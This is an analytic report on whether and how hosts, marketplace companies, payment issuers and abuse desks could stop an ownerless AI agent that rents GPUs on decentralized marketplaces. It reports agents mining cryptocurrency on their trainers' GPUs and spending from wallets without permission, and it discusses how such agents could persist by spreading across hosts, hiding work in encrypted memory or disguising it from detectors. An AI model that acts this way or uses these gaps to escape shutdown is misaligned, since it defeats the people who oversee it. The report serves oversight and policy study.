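# Who can evict a workload from a decentralized GPU marketplace

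## GPU marketplaces, their tenants and what eviction means

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once, so it is the usual hardware for training and running AI models. Most customers rent GPUs from a cloud company that owns the data centre, opens their account and bills them. On a decentralized GPU marketplace, such as Akash, io.net or Vast.ai, the machines belong to many separate owners, from hobbyists with a spare graphics card to data-centre firms, and the marketplace matches them with renters. The owner of a machine is the host (a "provider" on Akash, a "supplier" on io.net), and whoever rents it is the tenant.

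All three marketplaces are decentralized in the sense that their hardware has many owners, but they differ in where the rental agreement is kept, which matters a great deal for eviction. Only Akash keeps it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single firm can edit. Vast.ai and io.net are companies that handle accounts, matching and billing in their own systems.

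### The life of a rental

To rent GPUs on Akash, a tenant posts an order on the blockchain stating how many GPUs it wants, what type, and how much memory and storage. Each host's software reads the order and automatically bids if the host can fill it. Akash Network estimates in *Providers & Leases* that most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds. The tenant picks a bid and sends a transaction that creates the lease, the agreement under which one host runs one tenant's programs for payment. Confirmation takes about six seconds, roughly the time the chain needs to add one block. None of these steps requires a person on the host's side.

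The tenant then sends the host a manifest, a file that lists the container images to run and their settings. A container is a packaged program that runs in isolation on the host's machine but shares its operating system kernel. The manifest goes directly to the host over an encrypted connection and is never recorded on the blockchain, so the public can see that a lease exists, but only the host receives the full description of the workload. The host starts the containers and gives the tenant web addresses for them, by default under the host's own domain.

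Tenants pay from money they deposit in escrow in advance. Akash prices leases per block in millionths of ACT, a compute credit worth about $1. At 600 blocks an hour, a bid of 10,000 millionths per block comes to 6 ACT, or about $6, an hour. Either the tenant or the host can end the lease permanently by closing it. If the deposit runs out, the containers stop, and the tenant has to set up a new deployment to run them again.

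A host on Vast.ai installs the company's software on its machine and lists an offer with a price, an end date and the smallest group of GPUs it will rent out. When a tenant accepts, the offer's terms become a rental contract, which the host cannot change by editing the offer. The host owes the tenant a working machine until the contract's end date. Hosts have no established way to message their tenants, so a host cannot ask a tenant about a suspicion. Tenants can also bid for cheaper, interruptible rentals, which Vast.ai pauses when somebody else bids more, regardless of who the tenant is. This also stops the tenant's program, but the tenant accepted that possibility when it chose the cheaper rate.

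A supplier on io.net runs a worker program that connects its machine to the company's network. The company's systems manage the machines, handle the customers and measure usage for billing. The supplier's machine and the tenant each connect to an io.net server, which passes traffic between them. This means neither has to configure a firewall, but it also puts a company between the tenant and the machine, whereas on Akash the connection is direct.

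### Who takes part

Six kinds of party might refuse or remove a tenant, and not all of them exist on every marketplace.

| Party | Akash | Vast.ai | io.net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Bids on orders and runs the containers | Lists offers and runs the containers | Connects machines to the company's network |
| Marketplace company | None that has to approve a lease | Runs accounts, matching and billing | Runs accounts, matching, billing and the tenant's connection |
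| Auditor | Signs statements about hosts | Automated checks of hosts | Automated tests of hosts |
| Front-end | Akash Console, which tenants can bypass | The company's own site and tools | The company's own site |
| Payment issuer or processor | Issuer of any stablecoin the tenant holds | Card and cryptocurrency processors | Whoever serves the company's billing |
| Token holders | Vote on changes to the protocol | No token | Hosts stake a coin and earn it |

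A front-end is a website or hosted interface through which tenants use the marketplace. Akash Console is one, but a tenant can also send the same transactions from a command line. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer keeps its value at one dollar, and some issuers can freeze the coins in a given wallet. Vast.ai takes card payments through Stripe and cryptocurrency through Coinbase and Crypto.com, according to *Vast.ai*, an independent review of the service by Nanos, Nishball and Patel. Each of these processors has its own rules about whom it will serve.

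Everything in the auditor row concerns hosts. An Akash auditor signs an attestation that a host has certain properties, and tenants can restrict their orders to hosts that have one. Vast.ai's verification scores a machine's reliability. io.net tests whether a supplier's device is online and does the work it claims. These checks exist because tenants have good reason to worry about sending data to a stranger's computer, and they do little to help hosts assess tenants. Tenants on Vast.ai also have limited information about hosts. Nanos and colleagues found that a tenant there generally learns a machine's location but not the name of the firm that owns it.

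### Agents that pay for their own computing

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running code or sending payments, as well as to produce text. With a cryptocurrency wallet, it can buy services without a bank account, since it needs only a secret key to control the money. An ownerless agent runs and pays for itself, with no person or organization answerable for it. Someone might create one deliberately, or an agent might become ownerless because the person who launched it lost interest, disappeared or died.

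The nearest concept in the research literature is the self-sovereign agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define it by four properties: the agent works without real-time oversight, acquires and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself between machines, and adapts when conditions change. They describe four levels on the way there. A Level 1 agent lives on a sponsor's accounts and money. A Level 2 agent pays its own way, which requires that

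E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and the costs are those of model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Level 3 adds replication, which researchers test separately, and Level 4 adds the ability to rewrite its own strategies and code. Level 2 bears most directly on eviction, because Qu and colleagues locate its weak point in the host: whoever shuts down the instance can disable the agent regardless of how much money it has.

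An agent can be ownerless, meaning that no one is responsible for it, without having the capabilities that would make it self-sovereign. For example, a mediocre agent whose creator has disappeared is ownerless, and if it has a full wallet, it doesn't need to earn money until the wallet is empty.

Agents that pay for their own servers seem to exist, but the documented ones have a person or company behind them. Alby (2026), a company that makes bitcoin payment software, publicized an experiment in which an agent created a "child" bot and paid for the bot's infrastructure over Lightning, a network for fast bitcoin payments. The agent bought access to AI models from PayPerQ and virtual server hosting from LNVPS. Alby presents this as a first. A host with a complaint about the agent could have contacted Alby.

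Sigil, the creator of the Conway Automaton, defines an automaton as a self-replicating agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it cannot pay. On the same project page, Sigil mentions buying more physical servers for Conway Cloud, a service that rents machines to such agents. A known person therefore supplies the hardware, however independent the agent is. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, during which the agent paid for its own virtual machine in the stablecoin USDC. The account is written in the agent's voice, but a person could have written it.

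Another self-report, *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, is also unverified but more informative because it is unflattering. The agent spent $2,370 and earned $50, about 2% of its costs, and somebody else's money covered the rest. It tried five ways of finding work or readers, all of which had failed within the first 40 days. One publishing platform banned its account, another suspended it, a third limited its posting, a marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and a listing on another site brought no jobs. Qu and colleagues are more hopeful about revenue. They cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and benchmark results in which agents cover their costs on a range of tasks, but they concede a substantial gap between benchmarks and continuous work in real markets.

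Spore.fun comes closest to having no owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper about agents whose principals die, describes it as a system launched in 2024 whose sovereign agents hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to raise money and breed successors. Such agents can run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. An agent running there can generate keys that its deployer cannot extract, which weakens the deployer's control considerably. But Spore.fun is still a named project that people launched, and a machine's owner can switch it off without having the agent's keys.

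Other cases match less closely. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy servers with bitcoin and multiply from a single node that a human starts. Before full live deployment, the researchers ran the real node code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an internal OpenAI model spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real-world value, they paid fees on a test network rather than for computing, and the operator was OpenAI. Criminals have built an agent that runs on hijacked AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), but it steals its computing instead of renting it.

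As of late October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a truly ownerless agent renting GPUs on a marketplace. This is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it may seem, because an ownerless agent that paid on time would look to a host much like any other tenant who never contacts them.

As far as their accounts show, the self-paying agents described above also bought something other than GPUs: ordinary servers, answers from a model hosted by someone else, or both. A model provider could cut off such an agent, which might never deal with a GPU host. GPU marketplaces become the place to stop an agent when it runs its own model on rented GPUs, which any agent can do with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.

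### Two opposite intuitions

People tend to reach one of two conclusions quickly about such an agent, the first being that nobody can refuse it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) uses the term "permissionless compute" for computing that anyone, even a program on a blockchain, can buy "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, argues similarly in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that an AI system that moved to outside hardware would have no one to turn it off, because it would either be paying for the service itself or be running unnoticed on somebody else's bill.

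The other conclusion is that a wallet changes very little, since every container runs on a machine that somebody can switch off. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, distinguishes intelligence autonomy, an agent's ability to act on its own perception and learning, from execution autonomy, its ability to keep running when others want it to stop. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy. According to the survey, a wallet gives them no execution autonomy, because administrators can still shut down the servers. It does provide automation, since the agent can make payments without a human approving each one.

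Both positions are partly right. Renting on Akash doesn't require any single party's consent, and a tenant whom one host turns away can look for another. But each host can still refuse a tenant, because every Akash lease begins with a host's bid, and a host that leaves bidding to its software has chosen to do so. Aguirre's argument also infers safety from payment too quickly. Payment gives a host a reason to leave a tenant alone, but the host can still shut the workload down.

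The switch-off view is hard to dispute as a claim about hardware, but it is less useful as a guide to practice. The person at the switch has to know that there is something to switch off and has to want to do it. If the tenant has spread itself over several hosts, several such people have to act. These requirements are the same whether or not the agent has goals of its own, because its container occupies the same GPUs either way. Sceptics whom Gulf News cites object that the "rogue" bots of 2026 were working toward goals that humans had set, and they may well be right.

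### Stopping, cutting off and refusing

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "eviction" for three different acts. In the strict sense, eviction means stopping a tenant's containers against the tenant's will. The host can always do this physically, and a marketplace company may be able to do it through the software that hosts install. Cutting off payment means keeping the tenant's money from reaching the host, for instance when a stablecoin issuer freezes a wallet. Exclusion means refusing the next rental, which happens when a host declines to bid or a company closes an account.

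Each act on its own can leave a tenant able to run workloads. A tenant that loses its containers but keeps its wallet can rent again. A tenant whose wallet is frozen may keep running on money already in escrow. An excluded tenant keeps its current machines until their leases end. The permissionless view is mostly about exclusion and the switch-off view is entirely about eviction, so evidence for one often doesn't refute the other.

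These actions also differ in how many rentals they can affect. A host can stop only the workloads on its own machines. A company that runs the accounts could in principle act on every rental a tenant has with it. If a coin's issuer freezes a tenant's wallet, the tenant can't spend that coin from the wallet on any marketplace.

### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

The time to eviction has three parts. Somebody must notice that a tenant is a problem, somebody must decide to remove it, and somebody must carry the decision out. For host *i*,

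T_i = N_i + D_i + C_i,

where N is the time to notice, D the time to decide and C the time to carry out. If a tenant rents from several independent hosts, it is completely gone only after the largest of the T_i. One host that never notices makes that figure unlimited, however quick the others are.

Carrying out an eviction is probably the shortest part. A host that controls its machine should be able to stop a container within seconds or minutes, though this is an estimate. The other two parts depend on people, and the case of an agent called ROME shows how they can happen at different times. The researchers training ROME first heard of trouble from their cloud provider, whose security systems had flagged strange outbound traffic from the training servers, according to SlashGear's *A Rogue AI Agent Started Mining Crypto, Which Left Scientists Concerned*. The team at first suspected a faulty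 configuration or a break-in. They worked out that ROME itself had been using their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency only after they compared the suspicious activity with the agent's working periods.

In that case, the cloud provider noticed the problem and its customer diagnosed it. The alert was useful because the customer had engineers who could inspect the workload. If the tenant had no owner, the same alert would reach nobody on the tenant's side. The host would have to interpret it alone, with less information than ROME's developers had, and even they guessed wrong at first.

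### The example tenant

To compare the parties, suppose that an ownerless agent rents eight GPUs, two on each of four hosts, at $2 per GPU-hour, and has deposited $5,000. These figures are illustrative and not taken from any market. Each host earns $4 an hour, or $96 a day, which on Akash corresponds to a bid of about 6,667 millionths of an ACT per block. The agent pays $16 an hour in total, so the deposit lasts 312.5 hours, about 13 days, unless the agent adds to it.

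Suppose also that the agent runs an open-weight model on these GPUs, with a complete copy on each of the four pairs. One eviction then leaves three copies running on the other six GPUs. The agent would be easier to remove if the four pairs shared the work of a single model, because losing one host might then stall the whole model.

On Akash, the four hosts may be strangers in different countries, each of whom sees two busy GPUs and a paying customer. Each would have to notice the problem and decide what to do separately, unless somebody told them all. On Vast.ai, the same four rentals could belong to one account, and the company can see the whole account although no single host can. A Vast.ai host may also have divided an eight-GPU machine among several tenants. Cutting the power to evict one tenant would break the host's contracts with the others, so the host would need a way to stop only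 that tenant's containers.

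## What a host can see of a tenant's container

Each of the four hosts in the example has administrator rights on the machine that runs the agent's containers. These rights let the host read almost everything in a standard container. But the host may never find out what it is running, because most of the information arrives after it has committed to the lease, and no one is required to look. The machine also has no reliable record of whether a person is responsible for the tenant.

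### Before the lease

An Akash host bids without knowing which container image it will run. The order on the blockchain gives the tenant's wallet address, the resources it wants and the price it offers. Akash Network's *Console Bid Screening*, a specification for a tool that predicts which hosts will bid, lists what can rule a host out: total capacity, the number of GPUs free on one machine, GPU model, processor and memory headroom, storage, attributes and price. The container image can't be on the list because its name is in the manifest, which the tenant sends only once the lease exists.

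The manifest is never recorded on the blockchain, so the validators, who run the computers that maintain the chain, cannot screen images. A host that lost the bidding never sees the manifest, so it cannot warn the winner. Each of the example tenant's four hosts receives a manifest, but they can learn only one thing about each other from the chain, which is that the same wallet has a lease with each of them.

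Vast.ai hosts also commit first, since a tenant can take up a published offer without the host's approval.

### Once the container is running

On Akash, the manifest becomes a record in the host's own cluster, the group of machines that its software manages. Akash Network's *Lease Management* explains how a host can list and open these records. Each record has labels identifying the tenant's wallet and the lease, and includes the image name and the environment variables, which are settings that the program receives when it starts. According to Akash Network's *Environment Variables & Secrets*, these variables are unencrypted, although tenants often put passwords and access keys for outside services there. Vast.ai instances are Docker containers, and Docker keeps similar records on the host's machine.

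Vast.ai acknowledges in *Managing Instances* that hosts can technically access files on their machines. In its *Security FAQ*, the company describes several barriers between tenants but says that protection from hosts "varies significantly", and it advises tenants to encrypt sensitive data and keep credentials out of their instances. It argues in *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance* that hosts have little incentive to look because building trust and earning verified status take time. That incentive and the contract terms limiting what hosts may do with client data may deter hosts, but they don't stop a host that decides to look.

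The most explicit account is *Pod Security*, from Lium, a comparable GPU marketplace. It warns that on a standard machine the host can read a tenant's files, environment variables and process memory, including any keys loaded there, although Lium's rules forbid it. An earlier version of the page adds that the host can observe unencrypted network traffic and modify or replace the container. The host can do all of this because the container shares its kernel, which the host's administrator controls.

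The table separates information that is "on record" from information the host gets only by looking for it. Information is on record if software the host already runs stores or displays it, though somebody still has to open the record to see it.

| Information | How the host gets it | What it might show about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Image name | On record | The software the tenant started from |
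| Manifest and environment variables | On record | Settings, addresses of outside services, perhaps keys |
| Logs | On record, if the program writes any | Errors and requests, sometimes prompts and answers |
| GPU load | On record if the host monitors its GPUs | How hard the GPUs work, and when |
| Files | Only by looking | Model weights, agent code, saved notes |
| Processes | Only by looking | Which programs are running |
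| Memory | Only by looking, with some skill | Prompts, model output, keys in use |
| Network connections | Only by looking or logging traffic | Destinations, timing and volume |

The information on record tends to be the least revealing. A host can use an image name to identify software it already knows it doesn't want, and can even close leases automatically on that basis. But many tenants use a stock model server that downloads its model after it starts, so the image name would be the same for an agent and for a small business. Akash also advises tenants to have their programs fetch secrets from an outside store at run time, so a tenant that simply follows good practice sends a manifest with very little in it.

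An agent built on a language model works in text, so a host that looks can often read its instructions, plans and results in its files, logs or memory, which is not true of most software. The host may also be able to read requests from the agent's users. A tenant's default web addresses on Akash are under the host's domain, so encrypted connections to them probably end at the host's gateway. The host sees only the destinations, timing and volume of the agent's encrypted connections to other sites.

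An agent that pays for its own lease needs some way to sign payments. If the host finds inside the container the private key of the wallet that holds the lease, it has strong evidence that the program can pay its own rent. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a person may have a copy of the same key. An agent might also use an outside service to sign for it, so the container of a self-paying agent may hold no key. A host that finds the key could also take the money, which is why Lium tells tenants never to put wallet keys on a standard machine.

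### Virtual machines and encrypted memory

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, processes inside one are invisible to the host, so the host's ordinary process list does not show the tenant's programs. The host still controls the software that runs the virtual machine and can use it to access the machine's memory and disk unless they are encrypted. It is unclear how common this arrangement is on Vast.ai. *Managing Instances* lists only Docker containers as supported, but Vast.ai's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also covers isolation with KVM, a system for running virtual machines on Linux.

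Encrypted memory hides much more from the host. Akash offers it as an experimental option called Confidential Compute, which a tenant requests with one line in its deployment file. The container then runs in a trusted execution environment, here a small virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. According to Akash Network, the virtual machine also unpacks the container image internally. The host can no longer see the container's files, processes or memory. If the tenant also requests GPU protection, the host loses most of the information about GPU load, because it hands the whole GPU over to the virtual machine and, according to Akash Network's *Confidential Compute via Kata Containers*, the GPU's performance counters are off in this mode.

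The manifest still goes to the host, so the host can read the image name. Akash currently accepts only public images for confidential workloads, so the host can also download the image and study it, though the image won't include anything the program fetches later. The host can see where traffic goes and how much power the GPU draws. It also knows about the request for confidentiality before it bids, because Akash lists it as a requirement in the order. A host that wants to be able to inspect its tenants can decline to offer the feature.

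Few hosts can offer confidential containers. Akash Network lists only NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as compatible, and only with recent AMD or Intel server processors, which excludes a hobbyist with an older gaming card. The example tenant rents two GPUs per host, but NVIDIA's standard software assigns a confidential container either one GPU, on ordinary cards, or all eight, on NVIDIA's integrated eight-GPU servers. A host would need a custom configuration to offer two. The loss of speed is a smaller obstacle, since Akash puts the overhead of memory encryption at about 1–5%, not counting any overhead from GPU protection.

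The encryption isn't absolute either, because the host has physical access to the machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025, in which researchers with physical access forged the hardware's report that a protected environment was genuine. Intel and AMD treat such physical attacks as out of scope. A GPU host seems unlikely to mount one just to find out what a paying customer is doing.

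### Classifying work by power, counters and traffic

A host that can't read a tenant's data, or prefers not to, could try to infer the kind of work from measurements. Several studies from 2026 test this, mostly for use by inspectors who want to know whether a company is secretly training AI models.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the study closest to a host's situation, because it considers a tenant who hides training from a cloud provider. Rahman and Tajdari took once-a-second readings of nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs report without slowing down the work, including power, temperature, memory use and utilization. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. When they disguised training using knowledge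 of how the classifier worked, it caught only 43–87% of the cases that used a disguise it hadn't been trained on.

A marketplace host probably couldn't build such a classifier alone. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted one to a single consumer card, its accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50%. When they fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work was over 99%. Hosts would therefore do better to share a classifier.

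Measurements of the power supply don't depend on the GPU's own counters, so in principle they could still work in confidential mode. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a data-centre GPU, and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. But their inference examples covered only the reading of prompts, not the generation of replies, which takes up much of a chatbot's time.

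*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a current probe on an H200, but did include text generation. Its method learns the pattern of permitted work and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. In 23.4 hours of recordings, false-positive rates were 0.6% for text generation and 0.1% for an idle GPU. As a continuous monitor, the method caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. These results are impressive, but every AI workload used the same model design with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

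The larger obstacle for a host is that Kimpson's method needs the operator to declare in advance what it will run and the inspector to record clean samples of that work. An Akash tenant declares nothing about its work beyond its manifest. The method also depends heavily on complete samples. When Kimpson fitted and calibrated the monitor on text generation alone, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) attempts something similar for a whole building's power draw, but so far only with synthetic data.

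All these studies of power and counters benefit from a physical difference between training and inference. For the same amount of text, training takes roughly three times as much computation, because the machine also works backwards through the model to adjust it. Serving a model to an agent does not differ in any comparable way from serving the same model to a shop's customers.

Network traffic comes closer to showing what an agent does. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded the encrypted traffic of 3,114 agent runs, some of them cyberattacks in isolated test environments, and tested 13 existing classification methods. The test set for separating malicious runs from benign ones had 20 malicious runs and 189 benign ones, so a method that called every run benign would have scored 90.4%. All 13 methods exceeded 90% accuracy, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious runs.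 Some did much better. Deep Fingerprinting, for example, caught 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged about two benign runs. The methods had particular trouble with malicious work that resembled a benign task, and the best of them correctly identified the type of task, out of five, 72.7% of the time.

Other studies also suggest that network traffic reveals some information about agents, though how much varies. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) finds that agents leave distinctive patterns in encrypted traffic. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026), an observer who sees only timing, volume and message sequence identifies the correct task type out of nine 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) reports 59.6% accuracy in identifying web agents from their internet address and provider, and 80.6%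 after adding the way they open encrypted connections. Browser details were the best single source, at 93.1%. The websites an agent visits can collect these details, but a host watching encrypted traffic cannot.

These results may also overstate a GPU host's chances. Li and colleagues ran agents that called a model over the network, and those calls produced much of the pattern. An agent that runs its own model on the rented GPUs makes the same calls inside the machine, so they generate no outside traffic.

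### Ownership leaves no technical trace

Suppose one of the example tenant's hosts inspects the container closely. At first it finds a server running an open-weight model, with GPU load that rises when requests arrive, just as it would for any customer's chatbot. Then it reads the files and finds agent code, a set of instructions and records of past tasks, which show that the tenant is running an agent. The host still has to work out whether anyone is answerable for the agent, and the available clues are poor.

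A host can't reliably tell from a wallet address, login records or files whether a person still operates an agent. Every Akash tenant who deals with the host directly is known only by a wallet address. A well-run service can go weeks without anyone logging in, and an ordinary trading bot also controls its own money. If a note in the container says that the agent has no operator, a person could have written it, or the agent could be wrong. A name and email address in the files might be years out of date.

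Inspecting a container can't establish who, if anyone, owns the program inside, because ownership is a relationship between the program and people elsewhere, and it can differ between two identical containers. Writing to the tenant would be a more sensible test, but Vast.ai hosts have no established way to do that, and an Akash host may have only a wallet address. The result would also be ambiguous, because many legitimate customers ignore messages from strangers and a capable agent could write a convincing reply.

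A host can object to what a tenant does without knowing who is responsible. Attacks on other computers, for example, can show up in network connections and logs. A rule against ownerless agents, whatever they do, would be much harder to enforce by inspection.

### One agent among 10,000 containers

Suppose, despite all this, that someone built a detector for ownerless agents. Nobody could measure its error rates properly at present, because there is no confirmed case to test it on. Assume generously that it catches 95% of ownerless agents and wrongly flags 1% of other workloads, and that hosts run it on 10,000 containers, exactly one of which belongs to an ownerless agent. The expected numbers of alarms are

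false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

true alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

The probability that a flagged container is the agent's is therefore 0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99), or about 0.9%. A host that evicted every flagged tenant would remove about 100 legitimate customers to catch at most one agent. The 3.06% false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for the easier task of recognizing training would produce about 306 false alarms. The example tenant has containers on four hosts, but even if four of the 10,000 containers were the agent's, the probability would rise only to about 3.7%.

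The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for a flagged container to have an even chance of being the agent's. A detector can reach that rate by flagging only the clearest cases, but it then misses most of the others. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) faced similar odds when they inferred the topics of encrypted chatbot conversations, with 10,000 irrelevant conversations for every one of interest. For many of the 28 models they tested, they could avoid all false alarms, but they then found only 5–20% of the conversations of interest. A detector tuned this way would probably miss a single agent.

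A host that runs 20 of the 10,000 containers should expect a false alarm about once in every five sweeps, assuming that errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a customer's chatbot that resembles an agent in one sweep will still resemble one in later sweeps. The same innocent tenant would keep setting off the alarm, and the host would learn to ignore it.

If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would cut the 100 false alarms to about one, and a container that failed both tests would have a 47% chance of being the agent's. But two tests that both look at GPU load or traffic are likely to misclassify the same chatbot. A complaint from someone the agent has harmed would be more useful than a second test of this kind, since it doesn't depend on how the workload looks from inside the host's machine.

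## How complaints from outside reach the right host

A complaint can alert a host that has never looked at its tenants, but the victim usually knows only the IP address the harm came from. Several organizations may stand between that address and the person who can stop the container, and each has to pass the complaint on before the next one learns of the problem.

### From an address to a tenant

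Suppose one of the example tenant's four copies starts guessing passwords on a small company's server. The company's administrator finds the attempts in a log, along with their times and the IP address they came from. The address identifies an internet connection, but the administrator can't tell from it that the machine belongs to a GPU host or which wallet is renting it.

The administrator looks up the IP address in a public registry, which lists the organization that holds that block of addresses and usually an email address for abuse reports. The organization may be a data centre, a home internet provider or a firm that leases addresses to other networks. Its abuse desk searches its records for the customer who had the address at that time and forwards the complaint. If that customer is the host, it has to work out which tenant made the connections before it can evict the right one.

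The complaint succeeds only if the victim finds the right contact, the abuse desk finds the customer, the customer reads the message, and the host finds the tenant. If, for illustration, each step independently worked 80% of the time, only about 41% of complaints would lead to the right tenant. Even if the complaint arrives, the other three hosts won't hear about it, because a victim attacked from one host's address has no reason to write to them.

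Akash hosts register on the blockchain and keep a publicly reachable connection point, so a victim who suspected Akash could try to find the host by comparing the attacker's IP address with those of registered hosts. If one matched, the victim could look up which wallets had leases with that host at the time, but not which wallet was responsible. Few victims would think to do this. On Vast.ai or io.net, a victim could write to the company's abuse desk, but would first have to know that the IP address belonged to one of its hosts.

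### Where complaints stall

The last step, tracing a complaint to a tenant, is hard when several tenants share an address. Containers on one machine normally send their traffic out through the host's address, so a complaint about an eight-GPU machine might concern any of its tenants. To tell them apart, the host needs a record of which container opened which connection, and when. Without this record, the host can't reconstruct it afterwards. It can either start logging and wait for the tenant to do the same thing again, or evict every tenant it can't rule out.

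Complaints about a host on a home connection can run into problems earlier in the chain. Home internet providers may change a customer's IP address, and some put many households behind one address. To identify the household, the provider then needs the exact time of the attack and the port number, which distinguishes connections that share an address. The victim may not have recorded both. Even if the provider identifies the household, it might send only a standard warning about an infected computer, with no mention of GPUs or tenants. A hobbyist host could then scan the family laptop for viruses, find nothing and consider the matter closed.

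Resold capacity puts more parties between the person complaining and the host. A host may rent its server from a hosting company that borrows its IP addresses from somebody else. Advin Servers, which does this, has agreed with its address lenders to act on abuse within a certain time. It gives customers 24 hours to respond to a complaint before it suspends the server, though resellers who warn it that they expect complaints may get longer. If three companies in a row each allowed 24 hours, a complaint could take three days to reach the host without anyone missing a deadline.

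Advin's rule also lets a company outside the marketplace evict a tenant without identifying it. Suspending the server stops the agent's containers and everybody else's, so a host with one bad tenant and five good ones has a strong reason to answer. But the rule requires only a response, so a host that replies promptly may have time to investigate before it evicts anyone. Advin reserves the right to suspend a customer's whole account at once when it detects suspicious activity, such as complaints about several of the customer's servers.

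All of this depends on the agent doing something that people complain about. Advin's prohibited uses include password guessing, phishing, spam and attacks that flood a website with traffic. The list doesn't mention AI agents or require a person to be responsible for each program. An ownerless agent that harmed nobody would probably generate no complaints, so the abuse desks couldn't help anyone who wanted to exclude such agents on principle.

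### Takedown times for other kinds of hosting

Outside GPU marketplaces, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that lure readers into clicking on malicious links, and checked over 13 months whether each file was still online. Files lasted longest on object storage, a cloud service for keeping large numbers of files, where they stayed up for an average of six months. Across hosting services as a whole, abuse lasted about nine months on average because attackers kept uploading new files to the same places.

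These times were measured from the first sighting of a file, not from a complaint, so a file might have stayed up for six months because the host ignored reports or because nobody sent any. The comparison with a GPU tenant is also loose. Anyone with the link can see a malicious PDF, while an agent's attack may be visible only to its victim. On the other hand, a PDF doesn't keep a processor busy or cause a burst of traffic, as an agent might.

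Published response times tend to have the opposite problem. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report their median time to act on a notice. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) criticizes these figures because they leave out the time the material circulates before anyone reports it. An abuse desk could likewise truthfully report a median of two hours even if the average victim took a month to report the abuse.

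*INFERMAL* (2025), a study of malicious domain names, measures the time from when a harmful web address appears on a blocklist to when the domain stops working or the company managing it puts it on hold. For some domains, the researchers also notified the registrar, the company that registers names for customers, so the effect of a complaint can be studied. But disabling a domain only removes the name. The agent's container would keep running on the host's machine, and an agent that mainly makes outgoing connections doesn't need a domain name.

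None of these three studies covers a GPU marketplace, so any takedown time for such a marketplace is an estimate. A few days seems plausible if a complaint reaches an attentive host through one or two companies, but there is no upper limit if the complaint stalls on the way.

### Akash's proposed deadlines

Akash Network's verification proposal, AEP-86, would set deadlines for hosts to answer reports. It would sort hosts into tiers by how thoroughly auditors have checked them, and give the better-checked hosts shorter deadlines.

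| Tier | Critical incident | Standard inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (Trusted) | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Level 1 (Established) | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Level 2 (Verified) | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Level 3 (Identified) | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Level 4 (unverified) | No deadline | No deadline |

These are proposed rules, not measurements of how quickly hosts respond. Token holders could vote to change any of the figures, and under the proposal's initial settings the marketplace doesn't enforce the new tiers until a vote activates them.

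The response time runs from when somebody reports an incident through the host's verified contact channel to when a person at the host sends a reply that shows awareness of the issue. An automatic reply doesn't count. The host doesn't have to fix anything to meet the deadline, so it could acknowledge a complaint within the hour and leave the container running for weeks.

A victim's complaint may not count as critical under AEP-86, which defines a critical incident as a "service-affecting incident impacting active tenant workloads or network security". Its examples are node outages, data loss, security breaches and network partitions. These all describe harm to the host, its tenants or the network they use, which favours a narrow reading of the definition. On that reading, an attack on an outside company doesn't qualify, because the tenants' workloads continue normally and nobody has broken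 into the host. The wording also allows a broader reading, in which a tenant that attacks other computers from the host's connection is a matter of network security.

The standard category doesn't fit much better. It covers non-urgent operational inquiries and minor issues, such as billing questions and planned maintenance. If a Level 3 host treated a victim's complaint as standard, the host would have seven days to acknowledge it. In that time, the example tenant would use more than half of its deposit. Adding "harm to third parties caused by a tenant" to the definition of a critical incident would remove the ambiguity.

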